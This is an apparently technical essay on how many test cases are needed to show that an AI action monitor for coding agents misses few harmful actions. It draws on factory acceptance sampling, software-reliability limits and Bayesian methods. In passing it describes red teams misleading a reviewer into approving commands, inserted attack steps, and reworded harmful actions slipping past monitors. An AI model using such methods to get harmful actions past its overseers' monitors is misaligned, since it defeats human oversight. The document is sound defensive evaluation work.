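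The buyer of a batch of parts, known as a lot, inspects a random sample of *n* and accepts the lot if at most *c* of them are defective. There are two ways for this to go wrong, and Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, gave each a name. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that contains the highest share of defects the buyer can tolerate. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot of the producer's normal quality. The terms translate to monitors as follows:

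| Acceptance sampling | Test of an action monitor |
|---|---|
| Item in the sample | A known harmful action from one severity band |
| Defect | A miss |
| Limiting quality: the worst share of defects the buyer will tolerate in a lot | The allowed miss rate for the band |
| Acceptable quality level (AQL): the highest average share of defects the buyer considers satisfactory | A miss rate at which the monitor should usually pass |
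| Consumer's risk | The chance of accepting a monitor that is exactly at its limit |
| Producer's risk | The chance of rejecting a monitor that is at the AQL |

Factories usually sample parts instead of inspecting every one. An action monitor checks every action it receives, and the sampling plan tests the monitor by giving it known harmful actions, much as a factory might test an inspector by slipping defective parts onto the conveyor belt.

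Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect, so their tables don't directly cover this case. A closer precedent is *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)*, a US Army ammunition specification that covers machines for finding critical defects. The contractor multiplies the highest expected defect rate by the machine's error rate, and the result must be below one in a million. The error rate is the share of defective parts that the machine accepts. This is a miss rate, so the calculation is the same one that gave the company its limits. To prove the error rate, the contractor runs known defective parts through the machine, which must reject all of them.

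The Army's test is fairly lenient, because a machine with exactly the allowed error rate would pass about half the time. The number of parts tested is 0.7 divided by that rate, or 700 parts for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A monitor with exactly the allowed error rate would pass the company's tests only 5% of the time, which requires more than four times as many cases.

### How many cases?

If a monitor misses a share *p* of harmful actions and the cases are independent, the chance that it blocks all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a monitor at its limit, this chance should be no more than 5%, so

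*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and gets 299 cases for a harm rate of 1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

| Severity band | Allowed miss rate | Cases, no misses allowed | Cases, up to four misses allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 20% | 14 | 44 |
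| Moderate | 5% | 59 | 181 |
| Major | 0.5% | 598 | about 1,830 |
| Catastrophic | 0.02% | 14,978 | about 45,800 |

A monitor with a perfect test score can still miss some harmful actions. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test of an AI evaluation system that produced no false positives on 20 components. The 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate was 13.9%, so the system passed, because the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate 20%. If the invented company's monitor blocked 20 out of 20 minor harms, the company could likewise conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor's miss rate for minor harms was below 20%.

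If a monitor's true miss rate is *k* times its limit, its chance of passing a test with no misses allowed is about 0.05ᵏ. A monitor that misses at twice its limit therefore passes only about 0.25% of the time. But the test also fails many monitors that meet the requirement. A monitor passes about 22% of the time at half the limit and about 55% at a fifth of it. To pass 95% of the time, a monitor needs a miss rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. Monitor Y, whose miss rates are exactly at the limits, meets every requirement but has less than one chance in 100,000 of passing all four tests.

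### The price of allowing no misses

A larger test that allows a few misses is less likely to fail a good monitor. The next table gives the chance of passing each of three tests for the moderate band, all with a consumer's risk of about 5%. A graph of the chance of passing against the true miss rate is called an operating characteristic curve.

| True miss rate | 59 cases, no misses allowed | 93 cases, one allowed | 181 cases, four allowed |
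|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

A monitor that misses 1% of moderate harms is well within the 5% limit, but it fails the 59-case test, which allows no misses, 45% of the time. Allowing one miss in 93 cases reduces the failure rate to 24%, and allowing four in 181 reduces it to 4%.

Dodge and Romig found the same pattern with lots of 1,000 parts. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed would have rejected 28.7% of lots of normal quality, compared with 4.2% for a sample of 170 with two allowed. Because someone then had to inspect every part in a rejected lot, the smaller sample led to more inspections overall, an average of 340 per lot instead of 205. Chirico (2018), in *Using MIL-STD-105 As a Process Control Procedure*, acknowledges the "emotional appeal" of allowing no defects but cautions that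 doing so doesn't protect the buyer any better at the chosen limit.

Auto mode missed nine of Anthropic's 52 real harmful actions, or 17%. That is under the company's 20% limit on minor harms, the mildest of its limits, but auto mode would still have failed the test, because a test with 52 cases and a consumer's risk of 5% allows only five misses. To tell a monitor that misses 17% from one that misses 20%, with the consumer's and producer's risks both at 5%, the company would need about 1,800 cases.

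The company also needs a test on harmless actions, since a monitor that blocked everything would pass all four tests in the first table. Thorsten Roberts, a US Army engineer, describes a similar practice for automated inspection equipment, which has to reject parts made with deliberate defects and accept good ones. Suppose the company can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless actions and wants a monitor with auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% to pass. If it tests about 2,070 harmless actions and allows up to 13 false alarms, the risk of passing a monitor with a 1% rate and the risk of failing one with a 0.4% rate are both near 5%. Harmless actions are easy to find because they make up almost everything an agent does.

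Using the same 5% consumer's risk in every band is only a convention. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 10% as the usual figure and suggests a lower one when defects are costly. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad it would be to wrongly approve a system, how bad it would be to wrongly delay it, and how likely it seemed to be unsafe beforehand. For the invented company, a 10% risk would reduce the minor test from 14 cases to 11, and a 1% risk would raise the catastrophic test from about 15,000 cases to about 23,000. Both changes seem to be in the right direction, although the company may struggle to assemble even the 15,000 cases.

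### Critical, major and minor defects

The best-known sampling standard is MIL-STD-105, which the US military used for decades and which civilian standards bodies have since adapted. In the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the edition known as 105D, defects normally fall into three classes:

- A critical defect is likely to make the product unsafe for people, or to stop something like a ship or aircraft from doing its job.
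- A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less usable.
- A minor defect has little effect on use.

The buyer can set a separate AQL for each class. For example, GD-OTS's *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), a munitions maker's rules for its suppliers, sets default AQLs of 0.65% for minor characteristics and 0.40% for major ones. These are much closer together than the company's limits, which differ by a factor of a thousand between minor and catastrophic harms. GD-OTS accounts for severity mainly through its rule for critical characteristics, which suppliers normally have to inspect on every unit instead of a sample.

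Clause 6.3 of 105D lets buyers require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects. Buyers can also inspect every unit themselves and reject the whole lot as soon as they find a critical defect, or sample every lot and reject any whose sample contains one. Dodge and Romig had already suggested that sampling might be unsuitable for vitally important characteristics if it was feasible to inspect every item.

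A monitor meant to check every action satisfies the demand for full inspection only if its coverage has no gaps in the catastrophic band. A company following the logic of clause 6.3 would therefore start by making sure that no action capable of leaking its customer records could run without review, because testing the classifier on more cases can't make up for actions it never checks.

Inspecting every unit doesn't show how well the inspection works. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, the Department of Defense's later standard, contractors normally have to screen every unit for critical characteristics automatically, or use a fail-safe manufacturing process. They must also sample the screened units to verify that the screening works. *MIL-DTL-18714F (OS)* applies this by setting inspection level II for minor characteristics, level IV for major ones, and level VII, the most demanding, for verifying the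 screening of critical ones. The equivalent for a coding agent is to have the monitor review every action that could cause a catastrophe, and to test the monitor most rigorously in that band.

#### Why the AQL can mislead

An AQL protects the supplier more than the buyer, because lots of that quality will usually pass. The Department of Defense warned that the AQL alone doesn't describe how well the buyer is protected against a single bad lot. In the 1989 edition, the smallest sample for an AQL of 0.10% is 125 units, with no defects allowed. With that plan, a lot in which 2.4% of units are defective, 24 times the AQL, still has a 5% chance of passing. A company that looked up its allowed miss rate in the AQL column would therefore get a test that was far too easy. It should choose its tests by limiting quality, which 105D recommends for isolated lots.

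The tables also don't reach the company's strictest limit. The plans in the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as 105E, cover AQLs of 0.01% or more, and the Department calls them unsuitable where suppliers can achieve defect rates measured in parts per million. The company's 0.02% limit for catastrophic harms is a limiting quality, not an AQL, so it can't be compared directly with that 0.01% minimum. To be confident of passing a test that allows no misses, a monitor would have to miss only about three catastrophic proposals in a million. The company can still use the formula to calculate *n* at such rates.

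### Stopping early

A company can decide before it has run every case. In double sampling, it runs one set of cases and adds a second only if the first result is unclear. The 1989 standard includes plans with up to seven sets.

For the moderate band, the company could start with 70 cases. It would accept the monitor if it missed none and reject it if it missed two or more. If the monitor missed one, the company would run another 30 cases and accept the monitor only if it blocked all of them. This two-stage test has almost the same risks as the 93-case test with one miss allowed, but takes an average of about 80 cases when the true miss rate is 1%.

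The company has to choose the rule before it sees any results. Suppose it runs the 59-case test, gets one miss, and then adds 34 cases so that it can use the 93-case rule instead. Each test alone has a consumer's risk of about 5%, but switching gives the monitor two chances to pass, which raises the combined risk to 7.5%.

A fully sequential test checks after every case whether the evidence is enough to stop. To distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 5%, the company keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results at 5% to their probability at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 5, and each catch multiplies it by about 0.96. If the company wants the risks of rejecting a 1% monitor and accepting a 5% monitor to each be about 5%, it rejects the monitor when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

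With no misses, the monitor passes after 72 cases, and each miss adds another 40. Two misses in the first eight cases fail it. On average, the test takes a little over 100 cases if the monitor misses 1% and fewer than 100 if it misses 5%, compared with 181 for the fixed test with similar risks.

For factory equipment, the saving may be in inspection time. In an example from Roberts, each inspection took about an hour, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with even 80% confidence would take about 1,600 inspections. Running a monitor on a recorded action takes seconds, so the company mainly saves the work of finding and labelling cases. It can also keep any unused cases for the next test.

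Stopping early saves the most cases when a monitor is bad. If a monitor missed 7% of catastrophic proposals, a test that ended at the first miss would reject it after an average of 14 cases. The company needs all 15,000 cases only to accept a monitor, so it makes sense to start with a few dozen and see whether the rest are worth collecting.

### Retesting after a change

Under 105D, the units in a lot should be made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. By that standard, a monitor with a new model, prompt or set of block rules belongs to a new lot, and the old test result doesn't apply to it. The company also needs a new test when the coding agent changes, even if the monitor stays the same, because the new agent may propose different harmful actions. That test needs new cases, since the old ones are no longer a sample of what the monitor will face.

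Changes that the company doesn't know about are harder to deal with. A vendor may replace the model behind a hosted monitor, as Anthropic has done with auto mode. The Army's ammunition specification calls for periodic checks of the inspection equipment's error rate as well as an initial test, and a company that buys its monitor should also retest it periodically.

#### What to do after a failure

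If the monitor fails, the company shouldn't simply run the test again. A monitor exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts on fresh cases. Under the ammunition specification, the contractor must find and correct the cause of a failure before rerunning the test. 105D lets suppliers resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit and dealing with the defective ones.

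Finding the cause of a monitor's miss means explaining why it allowed the action, not adding a rule that blocks that particular command. If developers fix the missed cases one by one and then reuse the same test, the monitor will pass even if it hasn't improved on anything else. For this reason, Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access.

Fresh cases are scarce even in the moderate band, where the invented company's agents make 500 harmful proposals a year. If the company released a new version of its monitor every month and tested each on 59 new real cases, it would need 708 cases a year. With the fairer 181-case test, it could test only two versions a year. It could reuse cases if the developers learned only whether the monitor had passed, but the cause of a failure would then be harder to find. A sensible compromise is to keep one set of cases for development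 and a separate hidden set for release decisions.

#### Tightening one band at a time

The military standard, 105D, also tightens inspection for suppliers with a poor record. Inspectors start with normal inspection and switch to tightened inspection if they reject two of five consecutive lots. They return to normal after accepting five in a row. If ten consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection, inspectors should stop sampling until the supplier improves. The switching rules apply to each class of defects independently, so a supplier with too many major defects can face tightened inspection for those while minor defects stay on the normal plan.

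The same rules could work for successive versions of a monitor. If two of the last five versions failed the 181-case moderate test, the company could reduce the misses allowed from four to two. A monitor at the 5% limit would then have a 0.5% chance of passing instead of 4.9%, but a monitor with a 1% miss rate would fail 27% of the time. The other three bands would keep their existing tests, so repeated failures on moderate harms wouldn't make it harder to approve the monitor for minor ones.

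The standard also permits reduced inspection after ten accepted lots in a row, provided that production is steady. This rule transfers badly to monitors because a new language model may behave quite differently from its predecessors, however well they did, whereas a factory that has made ten good lots will probably make another. It would be safer to use a good record to relax the periodic checks on an unchanged monitor than to relax the test of a new version.

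### Is the sample random?

Dodge and Romig described a random sample as one chosen by drawing numbered chips from a mixing bowl. A company can't sample harmful actions this way because it has no complete list of them, so it has to sample from all actions and label the results. At the invented company, one action in 1,000 is a minor harmful proposal, so finding 14 of them takes about 14,000 labels. Moderate ones are 20 times rarer, so finding 59 takes about 1.2 million.

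The best way to collect harmful actions for the test is probably to have a second language model search the logs broadly, then label everything it flags and a random sample of what it doesn't flag. The second model might miss the same harmful actions as the monitor, and the random sample would give the company an idea of what the search misses. Simpler methods would bias the test. Actions that the monitor blocked are easy to collect, but a test made only from those would find almost no misses. Actions that users reported exclude whatever the users didn't notice.

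For major and catastrophic harms, there are too few real proposals to fill a test, so someone has to write most of the cases. The formula then gives an upper limit on the miss rate only for cases like the ones they wrote. Kaur points out that a system can have a clean test result and still fail most of the time in deployment, if it fails only on a kind of input that is very rare in the test but common in deployment. The sampling arithmetic can't reveal this, so the company has to argue separately that its test cases resemble what its agents will propose.

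It helps to divide the cases into groups, as 105D suggests for lots with identifiable parts, and to sample each group in proportion to its size. A company might group harmful actions by the agent that proposed them, the system they affect and whether the user's request was vague. Vagueness is important because a monitor that did badly on vague requests would pass a test made up mostly of clear ones.

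Both 105D and 105E are designed for a continuing series of lots, and 105E assumes that the lots come from "a stable environment", which coding agents seldom provide. The mix of harmful proposals can change suddenly if, for example, the company gives its agents access to a new deployment tool. Also, unlike a part that an inspector rejects, a blocked agent may try another command. A test that includes only first attempts would therefore understate how often the harm occurs, so the company should include retries in roughly the proportion that its agents make them.

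### Are the cases independent?

The formula also assumes that each case tests the monitor independently. Harmful actions from the same session often don't, because they share a request and may share a misunderstanding. If a monitor wrongly treats the user as having consented to one action, it may well allow several related ones.

Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

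where *m* is now the average number of cases per session and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. The number of cases divided by the design effect is roughly the number of independent cases they are worth. With ten actions per session and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the company would need about 1,140 major cases instead of 598. If the correlation were 0.5, it would need about 3,300. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

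A simpler solution is to use one harmful action from each session. This removes the correlation within sessions, but it gives a session with one harmful action as much weight as a session with twenty. If the monitor does worse in sessions with many harmful actions, the test will understate its miss rate per action unless the company gives those sessions more weight. Cases from different sessions can also be related. If a test writer produces 60 versions of the same force-push, the sample is closer to one case than to 60.

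Running the same case several times doesn't create new cases either. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which described a test with five responses to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic reported four harmful cases out of the 328 prompts, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a figure closer to what users would experience. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* cautiously based its decision on its 20 components, although they produced 54 results under different conditions, all without a false positive. Treating these results as 54 independent cases would have lowered the upper limit on the false-positive rate from 13.9% to 5.4%.

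Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a monitor's verdicts vary. For an acceptance test, though, the company should decide in advance to count only one run of each case, because the monitor judges each action only once in real use.

#### Wrong labels

Mislabelled cases can decide the result of a strict test. If 1% of the cases labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect monitor would correctly allow them, and would therefore fail the 59-case moderate test 45% of the time and the 598-case major test more than 99% of the time. Rechecking only the misses would bias the test, since doubtful labels could only be changed in the monitor's favor, and harmless cases that it wrongly blocked would still count as catches. Two people should agree on each label before anyone runs the monitor. That would take a few days for the minor and moderate bands, but for 15,000 catastrophic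 cases it would be a large project.

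## Can tests show that a monitor is good enough for the worst harms?

Tests can show that a monitor is not good enough for catastrophic harms, but they can't yet show that it is. If a monitor caught every harmful action in 300 varied test cases, that would support a claim that it misses fewer than 1% of catastrophic actions like those in the test. But the invented company needs a miss rate of 0.02% on the catastrophic actions its agents actually propose, and they propose only about one every 20 years.

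### The classic limit

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. By the early 1990s, some equipment in airliners was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test such a figure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

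Fixing bugs as tests find them doesn't help enough. One program in the data failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a perfect record is worth. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the assessor has no other evidence about it, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

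*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand hours of perfect operation therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be perfect. Nearly the same rule applies to separate test cases. If every miss rate seemed equally likely before testing, a monitor that has blocked all *n* test cases will block all of the next *m* with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 catastrophic test cases without a miss, there is about a 50% chance that the monitor will miss at least one of the next 1,000.

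The limit is now widely accepted. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can't show a failure rate low enough for avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

The company's target, a miss rate of 0.02% or one in 5,000, is much easier to demonstrate than a billionth and takes about 15,000 cases. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. The exception applies to an action monitor for catastrophic harms, because it rarely has to judge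 a catastrophic action and could judge 15,000 test cases in less than a day at five seconds each. The company has enough computing time for this but lacks realistic cases, since its agents would take 300,000 years to propose 15,000 real catastrophes.

Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same shift when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the tests themselves, such as whether they could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also objected to readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

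### Evidence from outside the test

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer tests, but the reason has to be very good. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program tested for 1,000 hours. To conclude that it will probably run for a million hours without failing, the assessor must have expected it to run for almost that long before the test began.

A vendor's track record provides limited evidence that its next monitor will meet its target. If all nine of its previous monitors had met their targets, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the tenth would too would be 10/11, or 91%. This estimate also assumes that someone could tell whether the first nine had met a target of 0.02%. Mathematical proof is no more promising, because it can only show that a program meets a formal description of what it should do, and nobody has a formal description of what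 counts as harmful.

Littlewood and Strigini consider stress testing better for finding software bugs than for measuring reliability. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, but they argue that software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of events. The same seems true of monitors, since auto mode missed a smaller share of Apollo's synthetic attacks than of real harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated red teams found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI can use those findings to fix the reviewer, but they don't show how often it would fail in ordinary use.

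### Conservative Bayesian inference

The usual acceptance test limits the chance that a bad monitor will pass. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, a Bayesian assessor instead calculates the probability that the failure rate is below the acceptable limit, given the test results and a prior distribution. Few people can justify a complete prior distribution, which gives how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test.

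Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini and others developed, requires less from the assessor, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then gives the least favourable result from all the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies it to a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, much as an action monitor does.

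Suppose a reviewer at the invented company believes, with probability *a*, that the monitor misses no more than 0.01% of catastrophic proposals, half the allowed rate. The reviewer has no view about how bad the monitor is otherwise. After *n* cases without a miss, the least favourable assumption is that a good monitor misses exactly 0.01% and a bad one only just over 0.02%, because a barely bad monitor is the hardest to expose. The reviewer's confidence that the monitor meets the limit is then at least

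*a* × 0.9999ⁿ / (*a* × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − *a*) × 0.9998ⁿ).

| Confidence before the test | Cases without a miss needed for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 50% | about 29,400 |
| 10% | about 51,400 |

A reviewer who is already 90% sure needs about half as many cases as the standard test, while one who starts at even odds needs about twice as many. Evidence about a language model seems unlikely to justify starting at 90%, so for this company the method mostly shows how much the conclusion depends on prior trust. More cautious assumptions can increase the number of cases needed much further. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), a claim that took 4,602 successful demands to support with an ordinary prior took between about 39,000 and 52,000 with conservative ones.

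A single miss can reduce the conservative confidence to zero. This happens if the reviewer hasn't ruled out that a good monitor is perfect, because on the least favourable reading the miss then came from a bad monitor. No number of later successes can restore the confidence. The reviewer can avoid this by assuming that the true miss rate is at least, say, one in a million, which seems a safe assumption for a language model. If the reviewer gave the monitor even odds of being good before testing, one miss then raises the number of test cases needed from about 29,400 to about 41,400.

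Salako and Muhammad also found that assessors can become overconfident if their records don't separate missed dangers from false alarms. With some prior beliefs, a single failure permanently destroyed the assessor's confidence if its type was known, but the assessor could regain confidence if the type was unknown. Customers could become overconfident in the same way if a vendor publishes only its monitor's overall accuracy, because they can't tell which type its failures were.

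Prior evidence helps most when a safeguard might be perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo studied an assessor who thinks a program may have no faults but doesn't know how often it would fail if it had some. If the company were 90% sure that a simple rule against uploading the customer database had no faults, then after any number of successful tests, the rule would have at least a 97% chance of passing the same number again. With no prior evidence, the chance would be about 50%. Any failure in the tests would reduce this minimum to zero. The company might be justified in having that much confidence in a short rule, but not in a language model's judgement.

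The company could also deploy the monitor in stages, giving the agents more access as the record of safe operation grows. Carmakers do something similar with self-driving cars, a practice Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider the practice inevitable because claims of very high safety have a real chance of being wrong, and they use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) similarly argues that expensive analyses of very improbable accidents are often wrong, even when no one acts in bad faith.

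Staged deployment would work for the company's major harms, since the company would notice within weeks if a monitor missed them all. It would show very little about catastrophes, because even with a monitor that missed every catastrophic proposal, the company would have a 95% chance of getting through the monitor's first year without a catastrophe.

### Writing the cases

Coding agents hardly ever propose catastrophic actions in real logs, so evaluators have to write examples. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review's safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few rare, dangerous situations.

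For Watcher Live, Apollo Research began by listing the failures that a monitor has to stop in real time, such as leaks of private data and deletions of infrastructure, where the harm is immediate and hard to undo. One researcher labelled more than 100 attack steps by hand and found a few inconsistencies in the severity scale. Apollo used these to improve the scale.

For the remaining labels, Apollo got the best results from models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol when they had to write out their reasoning. When models disagreed, Apollo found that having others judge the case blind could help. Apollo inserted failures into its own sessions and into sessions from SWE-chat.

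Apollo prefers real sessions to the artificial environments common in safety research because real sessions are more complex and give an attacker more options. Insertion also solves the shortage of severe examples, since it can produce a severity 10 action on demand. But an inserted action may not fit what came before it, which could make it easier to notice than a real one. A real agent might leak customer records after a series of reasonable steps from an ordinary request, so that the leak looked like part of the job.

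### What a perfect score is worth

Watcher Live blocked every test call at severity 9 and 10, but a perfect score on *n* independent cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for such cases is below about 3/*n*. Apollo doesn't report *n* for these two levels. Even if all 1,965 calls in the set were at these levels, the test could show only that the miss rate is below about 0.15%, with the same confidence.

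| Calls at severity 9 and 10 | Upper limit on the miss rate | Multiple of the company's 0.02% limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% | 290 |
| 393, if the ten levels were equally common | 0.76% | 38 |
| 1,965, if every call were at 9 or 10 | 0.15% | 8 |
| 14,978 | 0.02% | 1 |

Watcher may be far better than these limits suggest. But no possible value of *n* would let the company conclude from this test that Watcher is good enough. With 393 calls, the company would have to allow for an expected loss of up to $380,000 a year from catastrophes, and it is willing to accept only $10,000.

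### What the test really measures

Even 15,000 written cases would measure the monitor's miss rate only on the mix of cases the evaluators chose. Suppose the monitor misses 0.1% of catastrophic proposals that are openly destructive and 30% of those that look routine, like the `make migrate` command that dropped three tables. If 5% of the test cases look routine but half of the real ones do, the measured miss rate is 1.6% and the true rate is 15%.

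Evaluators could correct the result if they knew the real mixture of catastrophes, but nobody can learn that mixture from an event that happens once in 20 years. Reporting a separate miss rate for each kind of catastrophe and judging the monitor by the highest rate would be safer, but the company would then need 15,000 cases of each kind.

#### Wrong severity labels

The severity label on a catastrophic test command is a prediction, because nobody runs the command to see what it destroys. Real actions that a monitor blocks have the same problem, since nobody sees what they would have done. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake.

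For *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), Apollo Research had three language models score 1,094 agent sessions for severity. With the full prompt, their scores differed from Apollo's reference labels by about one point on average. The difference was 0.6 points for unwanted deletions and 1.4 for safety and security problems. A one-point difference is enough to turn a 9 into an 8. Assuming the ten levels in Watcher's test set were equally common, Watcher missed about 42 calls labelled 8 and none labelled 9 or 10. If two of those 42 should have been labelled 9, Watcher's miss rate at the top two levels would be about 0.5% instead of zero.

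The reference labels in that study also came from language models, and Apollo warns that this can make the comparison circular. Watcher's test has a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 makes Watcher's final decisions, and a closely related model was among the best at producing labels. If both models underrate the same harm, it gets a low label, and the monitor's decision to allow it counts as correct. Anyone checking the most severe cases by hand should therefore also check cases labelled 7 and 8 for harms that should have been rated higher.

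#### Many versions of one disaster

A company that needs 15,000 test cases of catastrophic actions will be tempted to write 100 and have a language model produce 150 versions of each. If the results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the 15,000 cases provide as much evidence as about 940 independent ones. A perfect score would then put an upper limit of only about 0.3% on the miss rate. If the correlation is 0.5, they provide as much evidence as about 200 independent cases, and the limit is 1.5%.

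Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't remove this problem, because most of its results also assume independent tests. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably. Writing new scenarios is usually a better use of effort than writing more versions of old ones, although versions are useful for checking whether a change of wording gets a harmful action past the monitor.

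### Forecasting rare misses from common ones

Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the size of the worst flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record. The theory describes how the largest values in a sample tend to be distributed, so engineers can extrapolate to floods larger than any in the record.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use it to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, for example by sampling many answers to it, and convert this probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line to the points and extend it.

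A monitor's developer could do the same by running each harmful case many times. Suppose in a set of 1,000 cases, one case in 100 gets past the monitor at least 1% of the time, and one in 1,000 gets past it at least 10% of the time. If the line stays straight, each tenfold drop in frequency raises the score by the same amount, which here means taking the square root of the probability. One case in 10,000 should then get past at least 32% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 56%. Running each of the 1,000 cases only once could easily produce no misses.

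*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it runs each request only once. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

The forecasts are useful but rough. Jones, Tong and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 harmful requests. Their predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time. A tenfold error in a miss rate could be the difference between 0.02% and 0.2%, or between $10,000 and $100,000 a year for the invented company.

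#### When the forecasts fail

The method assumes that the ten highest scores follow the pattern of the extremes. With a small set they may not, and a different sample could give a different line. The method also needs probabilities strictly between zero and one, so it doesn't work for a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same case, unless the developer can see how close it was to giving the opposite verdict.

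The most important assumption is that the test cases and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind. They tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, so going from 400 severe cases to 15,000 would be well within that range. They didn't test whether cases written by an evaluator can predict misses on cases from real work.

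Extending a trend from mild harms to severe ones is even riskier. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the company's $10,000 harms and 0.5% of its $1 million harms. If its miss rate keeps falling tenfold each time the loss grows a hundredfold, it will miss 0.016% of billion-dollar harms, just under the limit. But leaking every customer record is a different kind of harm from damaging a branch, so the trend may not hold. If one catastrophe in 100 came from a command that looked harmless, and the monitor missed half of those, its real miss rate for catastrophes would be about 0.5%, 25 times the limit, and the results for milder harms wouldn't show it.

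Butler and Finelli warned more generally that researchers can check a model of failures only where failures are common enough to observe. A model that is accurate there may be wrong about much rarer failures, and one that is less accurate there may happen to be right about them.

#### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed to measure how often a model fails on a particular input. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from that version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, so they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

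For a monitor, the equivalent would be a deliberately gullible version that approves more harmful actions. If the real monitor made a mistake that the gullible one almost never made, the estimate would usually be too low. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a monitor over the internet won't have.

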